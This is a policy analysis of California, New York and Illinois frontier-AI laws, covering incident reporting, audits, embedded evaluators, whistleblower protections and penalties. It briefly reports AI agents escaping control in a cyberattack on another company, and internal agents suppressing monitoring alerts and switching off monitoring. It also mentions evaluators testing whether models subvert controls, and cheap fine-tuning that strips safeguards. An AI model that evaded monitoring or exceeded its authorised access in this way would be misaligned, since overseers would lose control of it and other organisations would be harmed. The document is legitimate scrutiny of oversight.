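He is probably right about SB 1047. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours of any safety incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of several ways, including a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft of its weights, or a critical failure of the developer's controls. It did not require an injury, so OpenAI could not have avoided reporting on the ground that nobody was hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack increased the risk of critical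 harm, much as it could dispute the last part of SB 53's deception clause.

The table applies the three rules to four events in which nobody suffers an injury.

| Event | SB 53 | SB 53 with OpenAI's definition added | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents break into another company and copy its confidential data** | Only if the deception clause applies | Yes | Probably |
| **Agents take over the developer's own systems** | Only if the deception clause applies | Only if the deception clause applies | Probably |
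| **Thieves copy a frontier model's weights** | No | No | Probably |
| **A test reveals a dangerous new ability** | No | No | No |

Legislators recognized the problem quickly. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said SB 53 seemed to leave "gaping holes" in what the state would learn about a significant cyberattack, and it was unclear whether any company was complying with the act. OpenAI made its request only ten days before that year's deadline for passing bills. Newsom's order in September and AB 1 in December came too late to change the law in 2026.

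The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual report on critical safety incidents by January 1, 2027. The office decided that the Hugging Face attack was not a critical safety incident, so the report might not include it.

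## Can anyone check what developers report?

SB 53 prohibits developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk but does not require anyone outside the company to check whether their statements are true. The 2025 California report on AI policy, which shaped the act, cited the tobacco industry as an example of what can go wrong without outside checks. In 1953, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds surveyed the medical research for the company and found that it tended to link heavy smoking with lung cancer. In January 1954, Reynolds and most of the other big American tobacco companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers saying that they believed their products did not injure health. The public did not learn how much the companies had known until the 1990s, through leaks and lawsuits.

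Requiring the tobacco companies to summarize their own research would have achieved little if nobody could compare the summaries with the research. AI companies have been more open than the tobacco companies were, and several have published alarming results about their own models, but a disclosure law still has to work on a company with something to hide.

Legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. The act relies instead on whistleblowers, journalists, watchdog groups, and the attorney general. For its September complaint against OpenAI, the Midas Project compared the company's published framework with its reports. That method can reveal a missing assessment, but not a false test result that is consistent with everything else the company has published. The attorney general can investigate further, but he needs a reason to start. His investigation of OpenAI followed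 an attack that was already public.

### What Illinois will require

Section 10 of SB 315, as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, sets out the yearly audit that California's and New York's laws lack.

The developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on what the auditor finds. The state does not license auditors or approve the developer's choice.

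The developer must give the auditor all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the act. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises, restrict note-taking and require confidentiality. These precautions are sensible for documents that could help a hacker or a competitor, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to spot contradictions across hundreds of pages.

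The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10. The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and disclose the audit's methods, staff and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

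Those officials can ask for access to the report, but the clause still lets the developer redact it. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports the state holds from public records requests, so legislators must have expected the state to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation. Sending officials the full report every time would have been simpler.

The act gives no reason for delaying the audits until January 1, 2028. Illinois's duty to publish a safety framework begins the same day, so an auditor would have no Illinois framework to check before then. This only partly explains the delay, because California has legally required the big developers to have frameworks since January 2026. The extra time may help audit firms hire specialists. The act also sets no deadline for completing an audit, so a developer could arguably hire its first auditor in December 2028 and publish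 the results well into 2029.

Other states should benefit from the audits too. A developer will probably use one framework for both California and Illinois, and anyone in California will be able to read the published report.

### Checking compliance or checking safety

An audit could check whether a company followed its framework or whether the framework was any good. Illinois requires the first kind. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an annual audit of the developer's compliance.

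Suppose a company's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the test is fifty multiple-choice questions. The company would pass the audit if its staff gave the model the test, recorded the score correctly and got the right manager to approve the release. An auditor judging the framework itself would ask whether a model with a low score could still help somebody make a weapon in a laboratory. Illinois's auditor can recommend improvements, but only to how the company ensures its own compliance.

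Financial audits have a similar limit, since an auditor can approve the accounts of a badly run company. But financial auditors check them against accounting rules that somebody else wrote, whereas in Illinois the developer writes most of the rules its auditor will apply.

Section 10 does give auditors one way to examine a developer's claims about risk, because it also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer has published a claim that its new model poses little risk, an auditor can hardly confirm compliance without looking at the evidence for that claim. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a cautious auditor might check only that the company had some evidence, while a bolder one could test whether the evidence supports the claim.

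The audit does not directly cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections of the act. The auditor could still examine the company's procedures for identifying incidents, because the framework has to describe those procedures. That would be useful because AI companies failed to notice many incidents in 2026.

### Evaluators inside the companies

More than a year before Illinois's audit requirement was due to take effect, the two leading American developers began voluntarily giving outsiders access. Outside evaluators had tested models for years, but often on restrictive terms. For example, METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a nondisclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

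In September, after details of the Hugging Face attack emerged, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

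Anthropic initially gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

The first results, on November 5, show the value and limits of this access. After reading a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other confidential data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. An Illinois auditor might never consider that question, because Anthropic prepares its risk reports under its voluntary policy, not under the framework it wrote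 for the law.

Readers could not check most of the reasoning behind METR's broader conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore knows that a competent outsider looked at the evidence, what it concluded, and roughly how much is missing, which is much more than SB 53 requires.

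OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four organizations. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behavior such as deception. Goodfire will analyze models' internal workings during training. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

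These agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is unfortunate because the public has no other way to learn about those models, and an unreleased one took part in the Hugging Face attack. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

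Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), it cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

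Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticized the agreements for their narrow scope and for giving assessors no access to Slack, where employees talk to one another. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners but thought it had not kept Altman's promise, and he seems right on both points.

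### What a statute would add

The table compares Illinois's audit with three of the voluntary arrangements.

| | Illinois audit | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main question** | Did the developer comply with section 10, including its own framework? | How large are the risks, and does the evidence support Anthropic's account of them? | How well do OpenAI's tests capture bad behavior? | Do models try to subvert controls, and would anyone notice? |
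| **Duration** | Every year from 2028 | Ongoing | Six weeks | Four months |
| **Limits on publication** | Redactions for trade secrets, security and legal reasons | Redactions of non-public information | Redactions, and nothing on internal-only models | Redactions, and limits on using employees' statements |
| **Who can end it** | The legislature | Anthropic | OpenAI can decline to renew it | OpenAI can decline to renew it |

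Voluntary evaluators try to find out whether models are dangerous, which is what the public most needs to know. Illinois's auditors will not have to investigate that. The main contribution of a statute is that developers cannot refuse to be checked. Those who invite evaluators in are unlikely to be the ones with the most to hide, and even they might stop cooperating after a damaging report.

This is the main complaint in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges answers that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas bank supervisors act for a government. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it overstates the case against METR's work. An evaluator without legal power can still embarrass a company, as METR's November report did. According to NPR, the report raised concern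 about how close AI is to improving itself and prompted calls for regulation.

A statute can also guarantee access. OpenAI decides whether Transluce may see more, but an Illinois developer must give its auditor whatever is reasonably necessary. If the developer refused, the auditor could disclose the refusal in the report, and the attorney general could argue that the developer had not had the audit the law requires.

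The obvious improvement would be to combine the two approaches by giving a legal right of access to evaluators who judge whether the safeguards work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a manageable method, in which the developer states specific safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or refute each one and publishes the result. This doesn't require an official list of safety rules, but the claims must be precise enough to be refuted, so a law would have to specify what they must cover. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when they make decisions. Illinois's law has the same weakness, because a developer does not have to follow its auditor's recommendations.

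### Are there enough good auditors?

There are few large frontier developers, so mandatory audits would not require many auditors. If ten companies each needed a team of six, the whole country would need 60. Critics often say that too few people can do these audits, and Gyges thinks that even METR has too few staff to check Anthropic. Auditors would be hard to recruit, because AI companies want the same people and pay them extremely well, but recruiting 60 by 2028 is not impossible.

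Compliance audits also need fewer AI specialists than METR's kind of work. An accounting firm that hired a couple of experts could probably qualify in Illinois. The danger is that it would check signatures and dates carefully but say little about the tests themselves.

The lack of agreed standards is a bigger problem. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for finance and for checking whether a company followed a written procedure. There is no comparable standard for judging whether a model is safe enough to release. This is a good reason to start with compliance, which an auditor can assess fairly objectively. Some standards are emerging. Transluce will describe its working conditions using one from the AI Evaluator Forum, though that standard doesn't cover how safe a model has to be. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said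 that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

Auditors may also be too close to the companies they check. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Illinois bans only financial interests and requires auditors to disclose other conflicts.

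Even the financial rule has gaps. An auditor whose fee does not depend on the result still wants the client to hire it again next year. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for non-audit work, and approved accounts that were badly misleading. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, requiring the partners in charge of an audit to rotate, and creating a board to inspect audit firms. Illinois has no rotation rule and no such board. It also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could sell consulting to a developer it audits.

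A related problem, lack of independence, has already come up among the voluntary evaluators. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may be useful to OpenAI, but it provides little independent scrutiny of the company.

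Companies also worry about security, since anyone who can reach a model's weights might leak them. Illinois's on-premises rule reduces much of this risk, and a compliance auditor mostly needs documents and logs, not weights. Trade secrets are harder to protect. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff still know one company's methods when they visit the other. Both companies therefore have a legitimate reason to limit what evaluators see, but they can also cite it when their real reason is less honest.

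Evaluators may also have to wait before they publish. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems first. Such delays are normal for security flaws, where early publication helps attackers. They make less sense for a finding that a model is too dangerous to release, if the company can release the model while the evaluator waits.

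### Employees as a check

An employee can notice things that an annual auditor would miss. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer cannot punish them for disclosing that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. They need reasonable cause for their belief, but they do not have to be right.

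Employees can report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

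California law already protected any employee who reported a suspected violation of the law to the government. SB 53 mainly adds protection for reporting dangers that are legal, which matters because the act leaves so much dangerous conduct legal. But only safety staff get this added protection. An engineer who maintains the company's computers and notices an AI agent copying itself to another server might not qualify, and a contractor doing the same work as a covered employee would not.

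California's act also does not protect employees who go to the press, and its list of people they can tell omits the Office of Emergency Services. Illinois's law adds its own emergency agency to an otherwise similar list. It also amends the state's general whistleblower statute, which covers employees outside the safety teams, to protect good-faith disclosure of "any violation" of the act. The amendment does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so read literally it would protect an employee who told a journalist, though a court might read it more narrowly. Illinois requires nearly the same internal reporting channel as California, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists stronger internal reporting among the Illinois law's distinctive features. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there depend on general labor law.

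None of these laws accounts for embedded evaluators. METR's staff at Anthropic work for METR, so they are not covered employees of the developer, and a nondisclosure agreement could bind them in ways it could not bind Anthropic's own safety staff. SB 53 also does not protect an employee who confides in an evaluator, because evaluators are not on its list of people an employee may tell. A worried employee at OpenAI would have a good practical reason to stay quiet as well. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Legislators could fix much of this by protecting evaluators and adding them to the list.

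In California and Illinois, members of the public, including evaluators, can report a critical safety incident to the state. Officials must review reports from developers but "may" review those from anyone else.

SB 53's whistleblower protections were in force throughout 2026, but no report made under them appears to have become public by early December. Employees may have made some, since the attorney general does not have to announce reports as they arrive. His first annual summary of employees' reports, anonymized and aggregated, is due on January 1, 2027.

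## Are the penalties and enforcement powers strong enough to change behaviour?

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company subject to that penalty, with annual revenue just above $500 million, takes in more than $1 million a day. The penalty is probably enough to make a company publish a document on time, but not to make it postpone a profitable release. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it used older laws with stronger remedies.

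### Who can sue, and for what

In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, and only from large frontier developers. The table follows SB 53 as the California Legislature passed it, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
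| **Breaches that carry the main penalty** | Missing or deficient documents, false statements, unreported incidents, and failure to follow the company's own framework | Same as California | Same as California, plus failure to have the yearly audit |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
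| **Penalty for operating without a registration statement** | None, as the act requires no registration | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
| **Private lawsuits under the act** | Only by safety staff, over retaliation | None | None |

Some sources still give much higher figures for New York. For example, one legal database shows the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026) with a $10 million penalty, which comes from the act's first version. The original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amendments cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A column in the New York Law Journal (2025) calls the new stakes "modest" and says that Hochul pressed for the cut. Illinois's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, had similar doubts about his own state's law. The law firm Fisher Phillips quotes him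 as saying at the signing ceremony that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", though he called it a beginning.

None of the acts defines what counts as a single violation. If a company goes 100 days without publishing a framework, an attorney general might want to count 100 violations. However, the New York and Illinois acts set a daily penalty for failing to register but not for a missing framework, so a court might well count only one violation.

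Smaller frontier developers have some duties but face no penalty under these acts for breaching them. A lab with plenty of investors and few customers could hide a critical safety incident without risking a fine under any of the three.

Victims of an AI disaster could not sue under any of the acts, but each act preserves people's rights under other laws. For example, if an AI agent damaged a company's computers, the company could still sue the developer for negligence.

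### What a fine deters

Under the standard model of deterrence, which the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968, a company that cares only about money will break a rule if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.37 million a day. The table shows how long companies of two sizes would take to earn back each penalty.

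| Penalty | Company earning $500 million a year | Company earning $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| **$1 million** | 18 hours | 11 minutes |
| **$3 million** | 2.2 days | 32 minutes |
| **$30 million** (New York's original maximum for later violations) | 22 days | 5 hours |

A $1 million penalty would also be small relative to Anthropic's costs. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every 13 minutes.

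A penalty can deter a particular breach if it is large compared with the gain from that breach, even if it looks useless in these comparisons. Suppose it would cost a company $50,000 in staff time to write an honest summary of a risk assessment it has already done. If skipping the summary brings a 50% chance of a $1 million penalty, the expected cost is $500,000, ten times the saving, so the company should write the summary. The chance of getting caught may be even higher, since anyone can see that a public document is missing.

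Now suppose the company's framework requires more tests before a release, and running them would delay the release by a month and cost the company $20 million in profit. With the same 50% chance of a penalty, the expected penalty is still $500,000, a fortieth of the gain from skipping the tests. The penalty would have to be at least $40 million to make the delay worthwhile. Even the $30 million maximum that New York first passed would have been too low.

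The penalty also does little to deter lies that are hard to detect. If a company falsifies a test result and has only a 5% chance of being caught and losing in court, its expected penalty is at most $50,000.

Most of SB 53's duties cost developers little to meet and result in a public document, so the penalties suit those duties reasonably well. The penalties are weakest where it would be expensive for a developer to follow its safety framework, which is also where the act could do most to reduce risk.

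An obvious remedy is to set the maximum fine as a share of revenue. The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent is about 11 days' revenue for a company of any size.

Higher fines alone could backfire, because they would give companies even more reason to keep their frameworks vague. They would work better alongside a minimum standard for frameworks. Fines for false statements don't have this problem, and California could raise those right away.

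The chance of catching a developer that breaks the law depends partly on enforcement funding. New York and Illinois charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering their acts, which should help the agencies keep staff. California's SB 53 has no such fee, although the state's Department of Justice had warned that it could not do the work without new funding.

### Costs beyond the fine

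A company may care more about its reputation than about a $1 million penalty. Businesses that give an AI agent access to their computers need to trust the company behind it, and a court ruling that the company lied about safety would help its competitors. The response to the Hugging Face attack in 2026 suggests that publicity matters. After details emerged, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access, and OpenAI asked California for a tougher law. No court had penalized anyone by then, though a state investigation may have added to the pressure.

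Reputation is an unreliable deterrent, however. It works only if people find out about a company's bad safety record, and even then customers may stay if the company has the best model.

An investigation can also harm a company. The attorney general can subpoena documents, and after a lawsuit begins, a judge can order the company to hand over emails and logs it would rather keep private. Executives have to testify. Other plaintiffs may then use this evidence. For a company with embarrassing records, this could easily do more harm than the penalty.

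Finally, the state could use California's Unfair Competition Law to fill some of SB 53's gaps. SB 53 has no clause allowing the attorney general to ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The Unfair Competition Law has one, and it applies to any "unlawful" business practice, which can include breaking another statute. For instance, a prosecutor could seek an order against a smaller developer that failed to report an incident.

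Penalties under that law can total far more than $1 million, even though the maximum is $2,500 per violation, because courts can count many violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, or $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. If a court found that an AI company had misled 100,000 Californians about safety and counted each person as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million.

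### The case against OpenAI

In February 2026, Fortune suggested that the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex might become a precedent-setting first test of SB 53 and expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines. By early December, neither that complaint nor the group's later one had led to a penalty.

The Hugging Face attack got a quicker response. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He said his department was also monitoring whether the rest of the AI industry was complying with California law. He sued on November 16, about four months after the attack.

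The caption of California Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and an 1872 public nuisance statute. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs cite SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. Bonta could still use SB 53 indirectly, by arguing that a breach of it was an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its experimental models under strict control, but broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". In his statement on the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Boone reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its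 practices and give up any profits from them. He is also seeking civil penalties.

Bonta and OpenAI disagree about how much the company has cooperated. Bonta says it answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to, and that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major lab has found. It says that since the attack it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions.

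OpenAI's point about being singled out is fair, but it is a weak defense. Although other labs' failures may justify more lawsuits, they don't show that OpenAI took enough care. OpenAI's later improvements matter to what a judge should order, but they don't settle whether its earlier statements were misleading.

The nuisance claim looks harder to prove than the claim about misleading statements. A public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company was a private wrong. Bonta argues that the testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. California courts have sometimes accepted broad nuisance claims. Paint manufacturers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to ten of the state's cities and counties after losing a nuisance case about lead paint. But in 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected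 a similar claim against opioid manufacturers.

Some of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own disclosures. According to Boone, Bonta cites the company's October report that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, and a later research paper on how capable models become harder to supervise. Bonta is entitled to use these disclosures, but other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer, which would undermine SB 53's aim of producing more evidence about risk. Leniency for prompt and honest reports, as in aviation, would reduce this problem.

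### Was SB 53 too narrow, or did older law already do the job?

Bonta may have chosen other laws because SB 53 was too narrow to use. It does not penalize a developer for losing control of a model or for testing it in a poorly sealed environment. He could have sued over OpenAI's failure to report the attack, but an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services had told legislators that no report was due, and OpenAI's lawyers would surely have quoted him. Bonta could also have alleged false statements or a failure to follow the company's framework. Even if he had proved three violations, he could have won at most $3 million under the act.

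Another possibility is that SB 53 was never meant to handle this kind of case, because older laws already did. The act's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws, so California's legislators expected the older laws to stay in use. Bonta had also warned AI companies that existing law applied to them. MLex, a legal news service, reports that he listed privacy, civil rights and competition laws, including one from 1907. Boone notes that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say its chatbot did to users.

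Both explanations have some truth, but SB 53's narrowness seems to matter more. OpenAI's alleged conduct, which includes breaking its safety policies and misleading the public about them, is very close to what the act prohibits. If an attorney general has that much evidence and still builds his case on other laws, the act's penalties and remedies are probably too weak to be much use to him.

The older laws are also a poor substitute when nobody has noticed a problem. Bonta had a public attack, a known victim and months of press coverage to go on. Without those, he might never have learned of the more than 80 times he alleges OpenAI lost control of its agents. A developer that describes its weak precautions accurately and has not yet hurt anyone would also be harder to sue. A court can stop a nuisance before it does damage, but it would want strong evidence that the damage was likely.

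SB 53 may make the older laws more useful, because it requires companies to publish statements about safety that a prosecutor can compare with their conduct. Before the act, a company could avoid making misleading promises by not making any.

If Bonta wins, a judge may write safety rules for OpenAI that do not bind its competitors. That would be odd in a state whose legislature chose to let companies write their own safety rules.

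### No power to halt a dangerous model

None of the three state laws lets officials order a company to stop training, testing or releasing a model because it is dangerous. New York's original bill would have banned some releases, but lawmakers removed the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls this perhaps the most significant amendment.

New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without first filing a registration statement. This resembles a license, but neither act lets the agency refuse a statement because a model is unsafe, and the basic information required is only the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact details. A company that never filed would owe $365,000 in daily penalties after a year, which is just over six hours' revenue for a company at the threshold of $500 million a year.

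SB 53 protects employees faster than it protects the public. If a safety researcher loses her job for warning the attorney general about a dangerous model, she can ask a court for a temporary order against her employer, and the court must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The act has no similar procedure for stopping the danger she reported, so the attorney general would have to seek an injunction under another law.

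The main argument for a power to halt is that penalties come too late. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, and the lawsuit came four months later. Penalties also deter less when the possible harm exceeds what a company is worth. A company worth $10 billion that risks causing $100 billion in damage cannot lose more than its $10 billion, so it has too little reason to be careful.

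California can already suspend a company's permits to run driverless cars. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Three weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that its vehicles were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. Another state agency later fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding details of the crash. Cruise could easily afford the fine, but it could not run driverless cars in California without a permit. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

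The comparison with Cruise is imperfect because Cruise needed a permit to begin with, and the department had years of experience with cars. No state agency has comparable expertise in frontier AI, and a mistaken shutdown could do a lot of damage if hospitals and businesses depended on the model. A governor could also use the power to punish a company for its politics. If an incident report could lead to a shutdown, companies would have more reason not to look for incidents.

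A single state would also face legal trouble, because the US Constitution limits how far a state can burden commerce with other states. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks New York's act is more likely than California's to survive such a challenge, because it covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York. A California order withdrawing a model from customers nationwide would be much more open to challenge than a duty to publish a document. It would also have no effect on copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

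These objections are strong for models that millions of people use, but weaker for internal experiments. Pausing a test cuts off no customers, and the company can resume it if the officials were wrong. A state could let officials order a pause of a few days when there is evidence that a model has escaped its developer's control, and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

Even this power would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI says it did not learn of the attack until days later. But the state could have kept similar tests on hold until OpenAI showed it had fixed the problem.

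## Do the bills protect innovation, as they also promise?

SB 53 has probably done little to hold innovation back, because small companies and developers of open-weight models have few duties under the act. But it has also done almost nothing to help innovation. Its one attempt to help researchers directly, a public computing cluster called CalCompute, has not reached the planning stage.

### Whom the laws leave alone

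The $500 million revenue threshold is the main protection for small firms. Frontier developers below it must still report critical safety incidents and comply with the whistleblower protections. But they need no safety framework, and their transparency reports need only basic facts, which can go in the system cards they would probably write anyway. Most AI startups have no duties under the bills because they build products on other companies' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer in New York. The definitions in California and Illinois have the same effect.

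Some smaller clauses help too. Under SB 53, a company can let outsiders evaluate an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report. California and Illinois stop cities and counties from adding their own rules for frontier developers. All three states can accept incident reporting under an equivalent federal standard, which would save companies some duplicate work. California's clause covers only federal rules, although Brookings gives the EU's AI Act as an example of rules the state would accept.

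Only New York exempts universities. From January 1, 2027, its law will not apply to academic AI research at accredited colleges in the state, according to the New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026). In California, a rich university that trained a frontier model could count as a large frontier developer, because the revenue test does not distinguish tuition and grants from sales. If Stanford trained one, it would need a safety framework, because it takes in billions of dollars a year. But few universities could spend roughly $100 million on one training run, so the problem is mostly theoretical for now.

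### A computing cluster without a computer

When Newsom signed SB 53, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented CalCompute, a plan to widen access to computing power, as the law's contribution to innovation. SB 1047 had included the same plan, with a report due a year earlier than under SB 53.

SB 53 provides for a plan for the cluster, but not for its construction. A 14-member consortium would write the plan by January 1, 2027, covering the cluster's costs, governance and users, and then dissolve. The consortium cannot start until the legislature sets aside money for it. In spring 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group, reported that the consortium had no members because it had no funding.

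*General Government and Statewide Issues*, a chapter of California's 2026–27 budget summary, includes $1 million to expand Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, but nothing for CalCompute. A summary can leave out small items, so this doesn't prove that the legislature provided no money. Still, with the deadline only weeks away, the state seems very unlikely to have a proper plan in time.

The coalition decided to write the plan itself. Under the name CalCompute, it asked donors for about $13,700, mostly to rent computing power. New York has put far more money into the same idea. A commentary in CalMatters (2025) describes the state's university consortium, Empire AI, as a $400 million initiative. A separate bill from the Illinois General Assembly proposed a public cluster called ILCompute.

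California's community college system has asked the state for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network, and the University of California is considering something similar, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). These projects are mainly alternatives to commercial chatbots. They might save money, but they probably wouldn't give researchers enough computing power to train a frontier model.

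### Would SB 1047 have ended open releases?

SB 1047's opponents worried most about open-weight models. The opponents included the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition's history of the bill. In August 2024, members of Congress including Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Newsom and the speaker of the California Assembly. The members warned that the bill would discourage open releases and that companies might leave California or withhold their models from the state. Two clauses caused most of the concern about open releases.

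One bill required developers to be able to shut down their models. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so a duty to shut down every copy would have ruled out open releases. But by the time the bill passed, amendments had limited the duty to training and to copies the developer controlled.

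The clause on modified copies was a more serious problem. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from their models and from "derivatives" of them. These included copies that other people had fine-tuned, unless those people had used enough computing power to become responsible themselves. Fine-tuning an open model to ignore its safeguards can cost a few hundred dollars, so a careful developer would have had to assume that somebody would.

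A developer would have had trouble defending in court the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon once its safeguards were gone, but would have had much less to fear from releasing a model that could do nothing comparably dangerous. Open releases would therefore still have been possible under the bill, though it might have prevented the most dangerous ones, as intended.

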